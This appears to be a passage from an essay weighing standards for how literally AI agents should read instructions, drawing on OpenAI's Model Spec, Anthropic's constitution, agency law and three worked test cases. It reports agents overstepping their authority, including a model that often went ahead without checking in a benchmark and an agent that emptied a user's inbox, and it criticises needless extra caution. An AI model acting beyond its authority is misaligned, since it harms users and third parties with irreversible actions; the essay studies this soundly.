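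OpenAI's Model Spec gives each principle a level of authority. No user or developer can override a root-level principle, but a user can override a user-level one by saying so. OpenAI moved the principle that models should control and communicate side effects from root to user level, a loosening that Mowshowitz regrets. The change has some merit, because a user who writes "delete them all, no need to check with me" has given clear authority, and an agent that keeps asking only gets in the way. The case for the change is weaker when the side effects fall on someone other than the user.

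An older version, dated 27 October 2025, gives more detail about scope. OpenAI (2025) required the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. It added that "no exceptions apply", even if going further seemed to be in the user's best interest. That wording is no longer current, though Mowshowitz found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

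In one example in the 2025 text, a user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The recommended reply offers to show a list of the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This is more care than a limit on scope requires, because the user had plainly authorised the deletion. The reply does more to prevent delegation regret than to enforce a limit.

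In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described agents as filling in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Of the four standards, the two-part one is closest to this description.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. As part of being helpful, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards". An unstated standard might be that new code should use the same programming language as the rest of the project, which few users would think to mention.

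Anthropic balances this against people's right to make their own decisions. It wants Claude to behave like a conscientious professional who stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do, and who points out mistakes but leaves the decision to the person in charge. When Claude works alone for long periods, Anthropic wants it to avoid needless waiting, for example by making choices that people can easily reverse, but to be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

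This is also close to the two-part standard, but Anthropic leaves more to the model's character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. With a rule such as "ask if the bank details have changed", users know what to expect. A model that relies on character may handle unforeseen situations better, but users will find it harder to predict. Rules don't settle everything either, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Almost anyone would ask about changed bank details, because they are a familiar sign of fraud.

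### Intentions and behaviour

Both documents describe what the developers want, but models can fall well short of it. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Under the 2025 text, agents were already supposed to avoid irreversible losses when the user's goals were unclear, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released the following July, still often went ahead in DelegationBench when the annotators would have checked first.

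AI companies also change how literally their models interpret requests. In its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned developers that the model followed instructions "more literally" than its predecessors, which had inferred more. Its guide for GPT-5, published four months later, had a section on controlling "agentic eagerness", with sample prompts for making the model take more or less initiative. Anthropic's 2025 guide for its Claude 4 models said that customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models might have to request it.

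Those guides describe old models, but developers still have to adapt their prompts to each release. By July 2026, OpenAI's documentation had separate guides for eight models or model families, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). Separate guides don't prove that the newer models differ in how literally they interpret requests. But the 2025 guides do show that the same request can lead one model to do more work than the next, so a model's usual behavior is a poor standard for how it should behave.

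### What the law expects of human agents

Courts had to decide what a loosely worded instruction allows long before software companies did. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American law, gives the rule in section 2.02. An agent has authority to do what the words or conduct of the principal (the person the agent acts for) state or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives.

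How far an agent may go in acting on a request depends on what it reasonably understands when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the phrase should be read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it, given the circumstances the agent knows about.

Suppose a shop owner tells the manager to get a broken window replaced by Saturday. The reasonable-agent standard, applied to the manager's authority, allows hiring a glazier and paying the usual rate, though the owner mentioned neither. It does not allow ordering a new shopfront, even if the owner would have loved one.

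The law also gives a limited role to what an informed principal would want. Under section 109 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), an agent's authority ends or is suspended if the agent learns of a change in value or business conditions and should infer that the principal, knowing of it, would no longer consent. So a principal's likely objection can remove authority, but their likely approval doesn't extend it to a new shopfront. An AI agent could follow the same rule by stopping to ask when it predicts that the user would object, and never taking predicted approval as permission.

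The comparison with human agents fails in several ways. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the principal's losses, which gives them a reason to be careful. This incentive doesn't apply to software, and a comment on section 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under that classification, the user would bear losses that a human agent might have had to cover.

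An AI agent also answers to several parties at once. According to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), Anthropic's constitution ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then the people who use it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a similar arrangement at OpenAI, in which developers direct an application and users direct the work within it. A human agent generally can't act for two principals with conflicting interests unless both agree. But someone who books through a travel company's assistant may never learn that the company told it to favour certain airlines.

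The legal test also depends on what the agent understands when it acts, but the software running an AI model may have deleted part of the conversation by then. If only the model's understanding at that moment counted, OpenClaw would have had authority to empty Summer Yue's inbox because its own software had lost her instruction. For AI agents, the test should instead be based on everything the user told the system, including anything no longer in the model's context.

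Human agents learn their principals' habits, too, and usually keep what they learn. A secretary of five years won't suddenly start reading the boss's notes more literally, but an AI agent may after an update.

### Three test cases

In one test case, a user asks an agent to fix a bug that prints the wrong date on invoices, and the agent discovers along the way that the same program rounds the tax incorrectly. In another, a user who has taken the same morning flight eight times for about $150 types "book the usual for Tuesday", but the fare is now $300. In the last, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder that five colleagues also use.

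| Standard | Tax bug found on the way | Usual flight at double the fare | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | Fix the date and leave the tax alone | Book it | Rearrange any of the files |
| Reasonable agent | Fix the date and report the tax bug | Ask before paying | Sort the user's own files and ask about the others |
| Informed user | Fix both, if the user would want that | Book it if the user would still want it at $300 | Arrange it as the user would like best |
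| Two-part | Fix both in a draft and explain the second fix | Book it if cancelling is free, otherwise ask | Propose a plan before moving anything |

An agent that follows only the literal request handles the tax bug worst. Its silence doesn't help the user, and customers keep receiving wrong invoices. The other standards differ on whether the agent should fix the bug or just mention it. The user may already know about it, a colleague may be partway through fixing it, or the accounts department may have chosen that rounding to match its own system. The agent can rule out some of these possibilities by searching the project's records, but probably not all.

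The two-part answer seems best if the agent keeps the tax fix separate, so that the user can accept the date fix without it. The user has a little more to read but may not need to make a second request. If the agent's edits reach customers as soon as it saves them, it should only report the tax bug. There is no disagreement if the date fix can't work without the tax fix, because the agent would then have to make both to do what the user asked.

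In the flight case, the wording favours booking, because "the usual" identifies a flight and sets no limit on its price. The user's history supports booking less than it appears to, because it contains eight decisions to buy the flight at about $150 and none at $300. The older legal rule about changes in value also suggests that the agent should stop if it has reason to think the user would object.

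Under the informed-user standard, the answer depends on why the user is travelling. Someone whose employer is paying for a trip to a meeting on a fixed date would probably still want the ticket, while someone visiting a friend might go on Thursday instead. An agent that guessed correctly would meet the standard even if it spent the $300 without asking, though the cardholder may find that hard to accept.

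The two-part standard allows the booking if the user can cancel it free of charge, say within 24 hours. Booking would protect the user if the fare kept rising, but they can cancel only if they learn of the purchase in time. A user who overlooks a notice that the agent has booked the flight has spent $300, which wouldn't happen if they overlooked a question instead. The agent should therefore ask before booking, unless it can't reach the user and has permission to book a cancellable ticket in that case.

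No standard specifies how large an increase has to be before the agent should ask. Few people would want to be asked about an extra $5. The user can settle this by setting a limit beforehand. In another example from OpenAI's 2025 text, the assistant proposes a $4,000 total budget for a business trip, along with its other assumptions, and asks for approval once before it starts booking.

Two of the standards fail to protect the colleagues' files in the shared folder. The wording of the request allows the assistant to move or rename them, because "tidy" covers both actions and the files are in the folder. The informed-user standard depends only on what the user would want, and an inconsiderate user might want everyone else's drafts out of the way. OpenAI does address other people's interests in its October text. According to Newsroom America, the company asks models to account for the foreseeable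 consequences of their actions and to follow relevant social and professional norms.

The reasonable agent would ask before touching the colleagues' files, but moving even the user's own files could break links that the colleagues rely on. The two-part standard covers this risk because everyone can see a change to a shared folder. If the agent applied the standard to each file separately, it would have to ask dozens of questions. A single plan showing the proposed folders and every item the agent proposes to move would need only one approval.

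The user's approval should be enough for an agent to move files if the team normally lets its members reorganise the folder. It isn't enough for the agent to delete a colleague's only copy of a draft, because people can't authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. If the user replies "just get on with it", the agent can move the files, but it shouldn't delete the draft until the colleague agrees.
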